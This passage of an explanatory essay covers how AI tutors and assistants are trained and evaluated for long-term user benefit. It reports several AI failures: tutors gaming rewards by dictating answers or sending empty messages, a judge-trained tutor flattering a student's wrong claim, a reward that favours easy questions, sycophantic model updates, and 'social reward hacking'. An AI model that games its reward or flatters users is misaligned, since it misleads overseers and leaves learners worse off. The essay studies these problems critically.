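The first increase in the penalty, from 0 to 0.5, removes most of the leaked answers and lowers student success by only about 5 points. Even the strictest tutor here does better than the untrained model in both columns. A version rewarded only for the judges' approval, not for the student's success, raised success by just 7.6 points.

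These leak rates are hard to compare with those in other studies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 29 percent of conversations, while Macina and colleagues found 93 percent for the same model. One likely reason is the later study's stricter rules. Its training judge also flags a tutor for naming the key method before the student has tried anything. The prompts also differed.

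The LearnLM results are a reason to be careful about judging tutors by a simulated student's success. Two experimental versions rarely gave away answers and got the highest marks for teaching quality, but they raised the simulated student's success by only 1.5 and 4.3 points. A developer choosing a tutor by that measure would have rejected LearnLM, yet a supervised LearnLM model did at least as well as human tutors in the Eedi trial. The versions and tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other.

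### Rewarding the next reply or the whole conversation

A reward at the end of a conversation gives little information about which of the tutor's messages helped. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues scored each message instead (*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, 2025). For each tutor turn, they collected up to four possible messages, one written by a person and the rest by language models. One model predicted the chance that the student's next reply would be correct, and GPT-4o marked each message against a list of good teaching practices. The researchers averaged the two scores and trained a small Llama model to prefer the higher-scoring messages.

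The trained tutor's messages had a predicted 0.65 chance of getting a correct reply, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its teaching score was almost the same as GPT-4o's. These are good results for a small model, but the predictor that produced the 0.65 also supplied the reward during training. That predictor had learned from MathDial, where GPT-3.5 played the students, so even perfect predictions would only show how GPT-3.5 would reply.

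The easiest way to get a correct reply is to ask an easy question. Suppose the tutor could ask "What is 3 × 5?", with a 0.95 chance of a correct reply and a teaching mark of 0.6. Or it could ask how to give two fractions the same denominator, with a chance of 0.4 and a mark of 0.9. The averages are 0.775 and 0.65, so training would favour the multiplication question. The teaching mark limits the preference for easy questions but doesn't remove it. Scarlatos and colleagues can change the weights, but they can't find out that way which question the student would learn more from.

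Chang and colleagues dispense with the student's score altogether. Their judge reads the finished conversation and rates eight qualities:

- accuracy
- not giving away the answer
- completeness
- a manageable amount of information
- guiding questions
- encouraging the student to reflect
- adapting to the student
- emotional support

If the tutor's ratings vary widely on one quality and barely at all on another, a simple average lets the first dominate training. The researchers therefore put the ratings for each quality on a common scale before combining them. The average rating from a separate judge rose from 69 to 84 out of 100. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half, but preferred it to GPT-5.1 only 43 percent of the time.

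The teachers' judgment is better evidence than another model's rating, because the tutor had not been trained on their opinions. But teachers can't tell from a transcript whether reflecting helped the student, only whether the tutor asked for it. Students in the physics experiment misjudged what helped them even in their own classes.

| Reward | Tutor's own accuracy | Giving away answers | Teaching quality |
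|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on a new problem, with penalties (Macina and colleagues) | Problem-solving unchanged in the largest model | 9% before and after in the largest model; 98% to 32% in the 14-billion one | Better on most tests, but no independent work |
| Success on the same problem, minus a penalty (Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues) | Better preserved than by training on example dialogues | 90% without a penalty, 5% with the strictest | Mostly rises with the penalty |
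| Predicted correct reply plus a teaching mark (Scarlatos and colleagues) | Messages free of false statements rose from 82% to 97% | Messages that withheld the answer rose from 94% to 99% | About equal to GPT-4o |
| Eight judged qualities (Chang and colleagues) | Rating rose from 86 to 89 | Rating for withholding answers rose from 41 to 77 | Teachers preferred it to the untrained model but not to GPT-5.1 |

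### When the tutor learns to please the judge

A small experiment in the appendix of *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) shows how a judged reward can fail. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B as a tutor, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The judge scored each conversation on five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner, each worth one point. The trained tutor began almost every message with some version of "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're..." and then repeated what the student had said.

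When a tutor repeats a student's words, a judge may think it is paying attention to the student. In one conversation, the student said that Pythagoras' theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle if you know two sides. The tutor called this a great insight, although the theorem works only for right-angled triangles. The researchers decided not to use the model.

Tio and colleagues worry that rewarding tutors for encouragement leads them to affirm students' mistakes, which would be sycophancy. GPT-4.1 found 40 such cases in about 148,000 words from the trained model and one in 679 words from the untrained model. The trained model's rate is lower, but 679 words is too small a sample to estimate the untrained model's rate reliably, so the figures don't settle whether the worry is justified.

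A tutor can also game a reward based on a test. While developing Eduardo, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and then ask the student to repeat it. The repeated answer became part of the student's own messages, so it remained when the software hid the tutor's messages. Other tutors sent empty messages and were rewarded for whatever the student worked out alone. The researchers looked for such tricks by reading conversations, so they could only address the ones they noticed. Their judge now rejects a tutor that dictates what the student should write.

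### Students who never lose patience

Simulated students are also more cooperative than real ones. Eduardo's student is instructed to collaborate with the teacher, who "has more experience in math", and is told that a test is coming. It has no homework in other subjects and can't leave the session.

Chang and colleagues measured how often simulated students showed frustration or disengagement in 500 conversations with each of three simulators. The rate was 0.0 percent of student replies in the two older simulators and 2.9 percent in their own, which they designed to track what a student knows along with traits such as attention and perseverance.

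A tutor trained on such patient students has little incentive to end a conversation. When Chang and colleagues began reinforcement learning, the average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, and they had to add a penalty for extra rounds to bring it back to 6.9. After training, the largest Eduardo model ended 53 percent of its conversations itself, down from 82 percent, and the rest ran to the limit. This could be a serious fault with real students, as it was for LearnLM in the Eedi trial.

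*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful comparison of simulated students with real ones. The researchers took real maths chats from Eedi, stopped each one before a student's message, and had a model write that message instead. Some models were given only a prompt, while others had been trained on real students' messages. The researchers then compared the simulated message with the real one in seven ways.

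| Comparison with the real student's message | GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | Llama 3.1 8B trained on real chats |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of move, such as answering or asking for help | 50% | 68% |
| Correct or incorrect when the real student was | 59% | 58% |
| Same error, when the real student made one | 2% | 5% |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Similar meaning (up to 1) | 0.55 | 0.74 |
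| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| How well it predicts the real tutor's next message (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The prompted model does well on the second row mainly because it nearly always answers correctly, and correct answers were the most common kind. It was poor at reproducing students' mistakes, and even with a summary of what the real student did in that conversation, GPT-4.1 made the same error only 19 percent of the time. Three people with maths teaching experience checked some of the messages, and their judgements followed much the same pattern.

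Models prompted to play students also wrote too much. Real students averaged about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 averaged about eleven, even when given a real conversation to imitate. When a tutor asked whether the student was happy to enter the answer, the real student wrote "yes", while one simulated student thanked the tutor and said which option it would choose.

The simple prompt was lightly edited from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used, so these faults probably affect tutor training too. The size of the effect is uncertain because the tutor-training studies used a smaller model as the student, which makes more mistakes of its own. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that nobody knows how high these scores could go. A real student might well give a different answer if asked the same question twice.

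For training a tutor, it matters more that the simulated student responds to teaching as a person would than that it is an exact match. If a hint helps the simulated student but confuses a twelve-year-old, training will produce more hints like it. Adak and colleagues treat responding realistically to teaching as a separate requirement from sounding realistic. Chang and colleagues found that their tutor's ratings rose by 11 to 15 points with all three simulators, so the tutor had not just adapted to one of them. But all three are language models and could share faults.

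Even if the conversation were realistic, the test would miss the delayed effects seen in the experiments on shuffled practice and rereading. Eduardo's student doesn't learn the way a person does, because nothing inside the model changes. It does better after the lesson because it can reread its own messages. It can't forget them by next week, so a lesson that leaves good notes scores as well as one a person would remember.

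### Evidence from people

In Adak and colleagues' review, 15 studies trained a tutor specifically to teach and 14 studies simulated students, but few measured learning in real people. The four rewards compared above come from studies that report no such measurement. Scarlatos and colleagues call this their most significant limitation and say they could not get access to enough students.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a trial in ten Taipei high schools. Some of the researchers also worked on the Turkish and chess trials. Students took a five-month Python course with a chatbot instructed to withhold answers until they had made a real effort. The researchers used reinforcement learning to choose the next practice problem, not to change how the chatbot talked.

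The system estimated three things about each student: their starting level, how good they could become at the topic, and how quickly they were learning. It updated the estimates using the number of serious attempts a student needed and the quality of their questions to the chatbot, both judged by a language model. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted performance, and gave the student the first problem in it. This simulated student is much simpler than one played by a language model, but the researchers had calibrated it with data from real students in a pilot.

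Half of the students got problems chosen this way, and half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Both groups had the same lessons and the same chatbot. On a written exam without AI, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The effect is small, but it adds to whatever the chatbot and the course taught both groups. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. It excludes, among others, those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

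Engagement and learning rose together in this trial. Chung and colleagues estimate that students given well-chosen problems did better on the exam because they were more engaged. They randomised the problems but not the engagement, so this explanation is less certain than the gain in exam results. It is plausible, since students have little reason to keep working on a problem that is far too easy or too hard.

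Tio and colleagues' main system divides the work in a similar way. A small program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the next topic, and a language model holds the conversation. Simulated students mastered the whole curriculum in 82 percent of sessions when TutorRL held the conversation, compared with 23 percent when Gemini Flash both chose the topics and held the conversation. But the researchers designed the simulated student so that it couldn't learn a topic until it had mastered the earlier ones, which favours a program trained on that rule.

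The Taipei exam came at the end of the course, when some of the material was presumably months old, so it probably tested memory to some extent. But the researchers report no later test, so we don't know how much students retained after the course. This matters because Adak and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Oreopoulos and colleagues in which immediate success and lasting learning did not always go together. A fair trial of a tutor like Eduardo would randomly assign students to either the trained model or the same model before that training, with a good tutoring prompt, then give them new problems to solve alone a week later.

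## Building long-term interests into a general assistant

The developers of a tutor know that its users are there to learn. A general assistant gets "What is 5/8 − 1/6?" from both students and cooks, and the same person may be both in one day. Someone who types "my sister isn't speaking to me" may want advice, a draft message or just someone to talk to. The assistant has to judge what the person wants before it can serve their longer-term interests.

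### How people divide the work

The best recent study of this is Shao, Zhao and colleagues' *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude website over two weeks in April and May 2026. Stanford researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic's software labelled and grouped the conversations so that nobody outside the company read them.

The person led and Claude assisted in 72 percent of conversations, and Claude did the work with little or no human input in 18 percent. Claude worked mostly alone in 59 percent of conversations about making presentations, but in only 5 percent of those about personal medical questions. Nearly every kind of task included the full range of human involvement, though, so an assistant can't tell from a message's topic alone how much of the work the person wants to keep.

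A user can also lead the work without wanting to learn how to do it. The cook decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, but he has no interest in common denominators.

To study learning, Shao and colleagues excluded the 30 percent of conversations in which the person wasn't trying to learn or understand anything. Claude taught in 67 percent of the rest, or about 47 percent of all conversations. Only 15 percent of this teaching was help with academic work, a smaller share than either health and lifestyle questions or software development. An assistant that taught only when it recognized homework would therefore miss most of the people who want an explanation.

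Little of this teaching looked like the tutoring in the trials. Claude mixed several methods in 61 percent of the teaching conversations, mainly went step by step in 17 percent, and mainly explained in 13 percent. Guiding questions, worked examples or analogies were the main method in the remaining 9 percent or so. This approach may suit someone who wants to understand a blood test result, but it is less clearly right for a student with an exam in a few days.

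People varied more in how they used the teaching than in how often they got it. Across 19 countries, the share of conversations that included teaching had almost no relation to an index of how prepared each government is for AI. But in countries that score higher on the index, more users asked for explanations (a correlation of 0.54) and fewer simply took the output (−0.46). With only 19 countries, many other differences between them could explain these correlations.

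These labels are rough, and they describe conversations rather than learning. For each label, the researchers compared a model's judgements with their own on ten public conversations. The judgements matched 56 percent of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until they matched on all ten. Because the same conversations guided the rewriting, the final agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on the Claude conversations. The data also leave out Claude Code, where people probably delegate more.

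### Guessing or asking

An assistant has some clues about whether a person wants to learn or just wants an answer. "Why isn't it 4/2?" suggests a learner, while "quick, I'm cooking" suggests someone who only needs the answer. A photographed worksheet, a school account or earlier conversations can also help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance from OpenAI on using conversations and memories in this way. But someone who was studying last week may only want a quick answer today, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the guidance also warns against generalising too far from a user's history.

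Shao and colleagues found that most people start with a vague, high-level goal. Half of the conversations ran into some difficulty, and an underspecified request was at least part of the cause in 61 percent of those, or about three in ten of all conversations.

Asking people whether they want to learn or only want an answer solves this but takes up their time. Suppose, for illustration, that we subtract 4 points for giving an answer to someone who wanted to learn, 2 for quizzing someone who only wanted an answer, and half a point for asking anyone a short question.

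| What the assistant does | Cost if the person wants to learn | Cost if the person wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 4 | 0 |
| Gives a hint | 0 | 2 |
| Asks which they want | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the chance that the person wants to learn is *p*, answering loses 4*p* points on average and hinting loses 2(1 − *p*). Answering is best when *p* is below 12.5 percent, hinting when it is above 75 percent, and asking in between. The range for asking is wide because the penalty for a question is small compared with that for a wrong guess. If the question irritated people enough to raise its penalty above 1.33 points, the assistant should never ask and should switch from answers to hints once *p* passed one third.

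Asking every time would quickly become more irritating. The assistant could ask once and remember the reply for that subject, or attach the question to something useful, such as "Both fractions go into 24ths. Do you want to finish it or shall I?" This delays the cook by a few seconds but leaves the student something to do. Giving the full answer and then offering to explain it is easier on the cook, but it leaves the student nothing to try.

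Asking people what they want also only reveals what they want at that moment. The student may have decided on Sunday to learn fractions properly, but say she wants the answer now because it is late. Shao and colleagues recommend that developers model how each person learns and where they struggle, as well as what they prefer. That would help, but the assistant would have to keep a detailed record of people's weaknesses, which some of them won't want.

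### What developers say they want

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It said it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits can also rise when users learn less, as with a student who comes back whenever she is stuck.

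OpenAI's fullest account of its intentions is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI describes a commitment to optimise replies for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is sensible, since time spent practising a skill is also time on site, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial. OpenAI also explains that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. A commitment about replies wouldn't by itself stop a company from choosing product designs based on how well they retain users.

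OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America, a model supports human agency when it leaves people better able to understand things, decide and act on their own. Care includes considering the situation of everyone affected and producing reliable work.

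In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail people in cases they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the person might respond if they had more information or time to think, and to raise those considerations with them. In its example, someone is about to send an angry email. The model can mention that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the person's own decision.

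Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging, and writes that Claude "should not actively optimize for engagement or reliance". Relying on Claude for a task can be fine, depending on what people intend and whether they "would endorse this reliance on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to program, and Claude should treat them differently from someone who has said they do.

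The two companies largely agree about the student and the cook but differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's constitution as concerned mainly with character and virtue. He also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is arguably an obvious case, since most people would welcome a word of caution before sending it. The student's case is harder because a tired student asking for an answer could reasonably want either the answer alone or help working it out.

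### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In March the company said such gaps can arise because training can lag behind the document, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

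The company released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, with that account. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of the difference comes from testing older models against rules written after them. The tests came out seven months before the new defaults on human agency, so they don't measure how well models follow those defaults.

Outside researchers have also found gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behavior. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to write test prompts from those rules and to judge the replies. It covered 16 models from six developers and found differences in compliance of up to 20 percent. It also cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which broke a rule OpenAI had already published. For Anthropic, the closest evidence is the test by Sharma and colleagues, in which one of the company's reward models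 did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies, so a good written principle evidently doesn't guarantee a reward that enforces it.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

One way to turn such principles into training is to reward a reply for how the conversation turns out, as *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) does. Suppose a user asks for help with a personal statement. The usual reward model scores only the first reply, and will probably score a polished draft higher than a question. But the draft will be generic, and the user will spend the next six messages fixing it.

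The CollabLLM method has four steps:

1. The model writes several possible replies, such as a full draft and a question about what the user wants to get across.
2. For each reply, a second language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. They do this more than once because conversations can go different ways.
3. The software scores each simulated conversation on how well the result meets the user's goal and how well the assistant collaborated, and subtracts a penalty for length.
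4. The average becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

$$\text{reward for a reply} = \text{average over simulated futures of }(\text{task result} + \text{interactivity} - \text{length penalty})$$

If the draft led to conversations scoring 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, it would earn 0.5. If the question led to scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it would earn 0.7, so the model would learn to ask.

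The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way and tested it on writing, programming and maths. On average, its task performance was 18.5 percent higher than that of the comparison models, and its interactivity, as rated by language models, was 46.3 percent higher. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent and time spent fell by 10.4 percent. This test with real users makes the evidence stronger than it is for most simulated training.

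The method works well for finding out what someone wants, so it would help the cook and anyone else who wants a task done properly. It helps the student much less, because the reward still stops at the end of the conversation. The maths test rewards a correct solution and penalises length, and in the fractions example an objective like that favours giving answers. Developers could give some of the simulated users a goal of learning and test them afterwards, as Macina and colleagues did with their tutor, but then the training would inherit the faults of simulated students.

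### Rating with hindsight

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang and colleagues, trains shopping advisers on ratings given after the conversation ends. A simulated customer chooses a product, finds out whether it has the features they wanted, and only then rates the adviser. Because the customer no longer has to predict how the purchase will go, an adviser gains nothing by making them more optimistic about it.

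In simulation, this kept satisfaction in line with the value of the purchases. In Liang and colleagues' study with real people, the adviser trained on hindsight helped participants reach their goals more often than the one trained on immediate ratings, and they were more satisfied with it, even though its training used only simulated outcomes.

Televisions are an easy case because the simulation can look up whether a set has 8K resolution, and the customer finds out as soon as they open the box. But when someone asks whether to leave their job, a language model simulating the next year has to guess how the new boss will behave and how much the person will miss their colleagues. If that model has the same optimistic bias as the adviser, bad advice will get a good rating. People know no more about the year ahead, but they can report back after living through it.

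A simulated future can also be wrong about learning, and a fairly small error is enough to matter. In the fractions example, a hint that adds 0.04 to the student's skill makes up for the correct answers it loses after 10 later problems, while one that adds 0.01 takes 40. If the student has 20 problems left and the simulation assumes a gain of 0.04 when real students gain only 0.01, the model will learn to give hints that lose more correct answers than they later add. The opposite error would teach it to give answers to a student who needed practice.

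Effects on wellbeing are even harder to simulate. Using a warm chatbot for four weeks changed people's attachment to it but had no detectable effect on their emotional health, and few people could have built that expectation into a simulator. Developers could check simulated outcomes against real ones by following up a small random sample of users after a month. Nobody has published such a comparison for most kinds of advice, so simulation is best supported where the consequences are quick and factual.

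### Noticing a problem after release

Training on simulations makes it more important to measure what happens to real users. OpenAI is developing a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite for this with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. Automatic classifiers find moments in de-identified conversations when someone is learning, and graders score whether the learner achieved their objective and whether the model taught well. Other graders track qualities such as persistence and planning in the same learner over time. Students also take standard tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory through ChatGPT before, during and after they have access, so that later results can be compared with a baseline.

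Following one person for months is a real improvement on rating one reply, but the graders read only conversations, which don't show what the student can do at the board. A student who types longer and more thoughtful messages may be learning more, or may have found out which messages get better help. One of the listed outcomes, "productive engagement", measures the frequency and variety of a student's learning interactions as well as their quality, so a student who has understood the topic and stopped using the assistant could score worse on it.

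The most useful data are exam results and classroom observations, which the suite includes only where a school provides them. OpenAI also wants to use the suite to improve its models. If it trains on the graders' scores, it will need another measure of whether students are learning, since its user tests of GPT-4o failed partly because they relied on the same kind of ratings as the training.

Other tests check the model's behaviour without following users over time. *HumaneBench*, released by Building Humane Technology in 2025, tests models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking about skipping meals. Each model runs with ordinary instructions, with instructions to put wellbeing first, and with instructions to disregard it. Every model scored better when told to put wellbeing first, and most became actively harmful when told to disregard it. Even with ordinary instructions, nearly all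 did poorly at respecting people's time and attention, for example by encouraging more conversation when someone had already been chatting for hours.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test something closer to autonomy in *HumanAgencyBench*. Their six criteria include asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. They found low to moderate support for human agency overall. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but were the worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values, a weakness that a single total score would have hidden.

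Language models grade the responses in both benchmarks, and most of the models tested in 2025 have since been replaced. Tests like these are quick enough to run before every release, which would have been useful for GPT-4o, but they can't measure how a reply affects a person. They could also reward an assistant for giving the cook a lesson unless the scenario makes clear what the user wants.

To measure how a new version affects people, a company can keep a held-out group of randomly selected users on the old version when everyone else gets the new one. Three months later, it surveys both groups or gives them a short task to do without AI. If the new version gets more thumbs-up ratings but its users feel lonelier or do worse without AI, the higher ratings don't show that it is better for them. Lonely people may chat more, but random selection keeps the company from mistaking this for an effect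 of the new version.

The numbers needed are small by the standards of these companies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. Zhao and colleagues found a difference in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations after people gave up AI, and detecting an effect that size takes about 1,600 people per group. If only 28 percent answer the survey, as in the second round of Anthropic's, the company has to invite about 5,700 per group. Surveying every user who was assigned to a version, including those who have since left, matters more than making the groups larger. People who quit because the new version was bad for them are the ones it most needs to hear from.

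If the new version is better, people in the held-out group go without it for months, and if it fixes a safety problem, keeping them on the old one would be wrong. The company could withhold only the change it is unsure about, such as a warmer personality. Even then, a survey won't detect the loss of a skill if people haven't noticed it, so the company also needs to use the unassisted task.

### Who decides what is good for the user

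One objection is that an assistant has no business looking after people's long-term interests. Adults are entitled to waste their time and let their skills lapse. The company doesn't know them, and the assistant sees only a few lines of text, so it will sometimes mistake a tired nurse for a lazy student. Being refused a simple answer by a machine, supposedly for one's own good, is insulting as well as inconvenient. Delegation can also be rational when help is always available. OpenAI acknowledges the objection in the Spec, writing that substituting the model's judgement risks "paternalism or worse".

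A partial reply is that the developer has to choose some default. Giving the full answer is as much a choice as giving a hint, and it suits some people's long-term interests better than others'. But having to choose a default doesn't justify overruling someone who has said what they want.

It is better to let people set the goal. The student can say on Sunday, "I'm learning fractions this month. Don't give me answers until I've tried." When the assistant offers her a hint on Tuesday, it is following her instruction. The cook, who gave no such instruction, gets his answer at once. The assistant should also make clear to the student that she is getting hints because she asked for them, so that she can change the instruction.

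OpenAI's system of defaults shows how this could work in practice. Users and developers can't override the hard safety rules, but they can override most other behaviour. The model may adjust defaults such as tone based on context, but truthfulness and objectivity change only if someone explicitly asks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first making the user justify the business. By the same reasoning, the model shouldn't lecture the cook about the value of arithmetic.

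If the fractions student can cancel Sunday's rule by typing "just tell me", the rule will fail on the nights she needs it. In the chess trial, students with the answer button knew it was bad for their chess and pressed it more every week. The fractions student could choose in advance how hard the rule is to cancel, for instance by having the assistant ask for one attempt first, or by making changes take effect the next morning. A delay she chose herself is much less paternalistic than one the company imposed. She should still be able to get out of it, since her plans may have changed for good reasons.

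Schools are a special case because the student isn't the only one with a say in how the assistant behaves. A school that sets up its own tutor can reasonably stop it from giving full solutions, just as a teacher can forbid calculators in a test. The school has less right to control what the same student asks her own assistant at the weekend.

A deeper problem with leaving everything to the user's considered wishes is that the assistant may have helped to form them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) address this in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They use the term *socioaffective alignment* for how an AI behaves within the relationship it forms with a user, where each influences the other and the user's preferences change. Most work on alignment asks whether a system does what people want, and treats those wants as fixed.

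Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe three conflicts that can arise within one person. What someone enjoys now can conflict with what is good for them later. People need room to form their own views while taking advice from a system that influences those views. They may also want an AI's company without losing human company. To judge how a person's relationship with an AI is going, the researchers draw on psychological research into three basic needs: competence (a sense of being able to do things), autonomy (a sense of acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (a sense of being connected to others). They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to win ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's wellbeing.

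The later steering trial, with the same lead author, gives this worry some support, since the warm chatbot left people more interested in future AI companionship. If the company then asked them whether they endorsed having a warm companion, more of them would presumably say yes. They would mean it, but the chatbot would have partly shaped their answer.

The account is more useful for spotting the problem than for settling it. Friends and teachers change what we want, and a student who comes to love maths because of a good tutor hasn't been wronged. Competence, autonomy and relatedness can also conflict. The cook who looks up a fraction instead of ringing his sister gains some independence but misses a conversation with her, and he can't learn from psychology which he should prefer. Still, a developer could use the three needs to decide what to ask in a delayed survey. The developer could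 also record people's goals before they have used a new assistant much and show them those goals again some months later, so they can decide whether they are happy with what has changed.

### Commercial and legal pressure

Companies have commercial reasons to keep people coming back. They earn more from advertising when people stay longer, and they lose subscription revenue when people learn enough to cancel. Other incentives work against this, since long conversations cost money to run and schools may pay for evidence of learning. But a company can see a fall in daily use the next morning, while effects on learning and wellbeing take months to appear.

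Lawsuits may add some pressure in the opposite direction. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Suits like these give companies a reason to prevent severe harm, but they probably do less to protect learning, because a student who never learned to subtract fractions is unlikely to sue.
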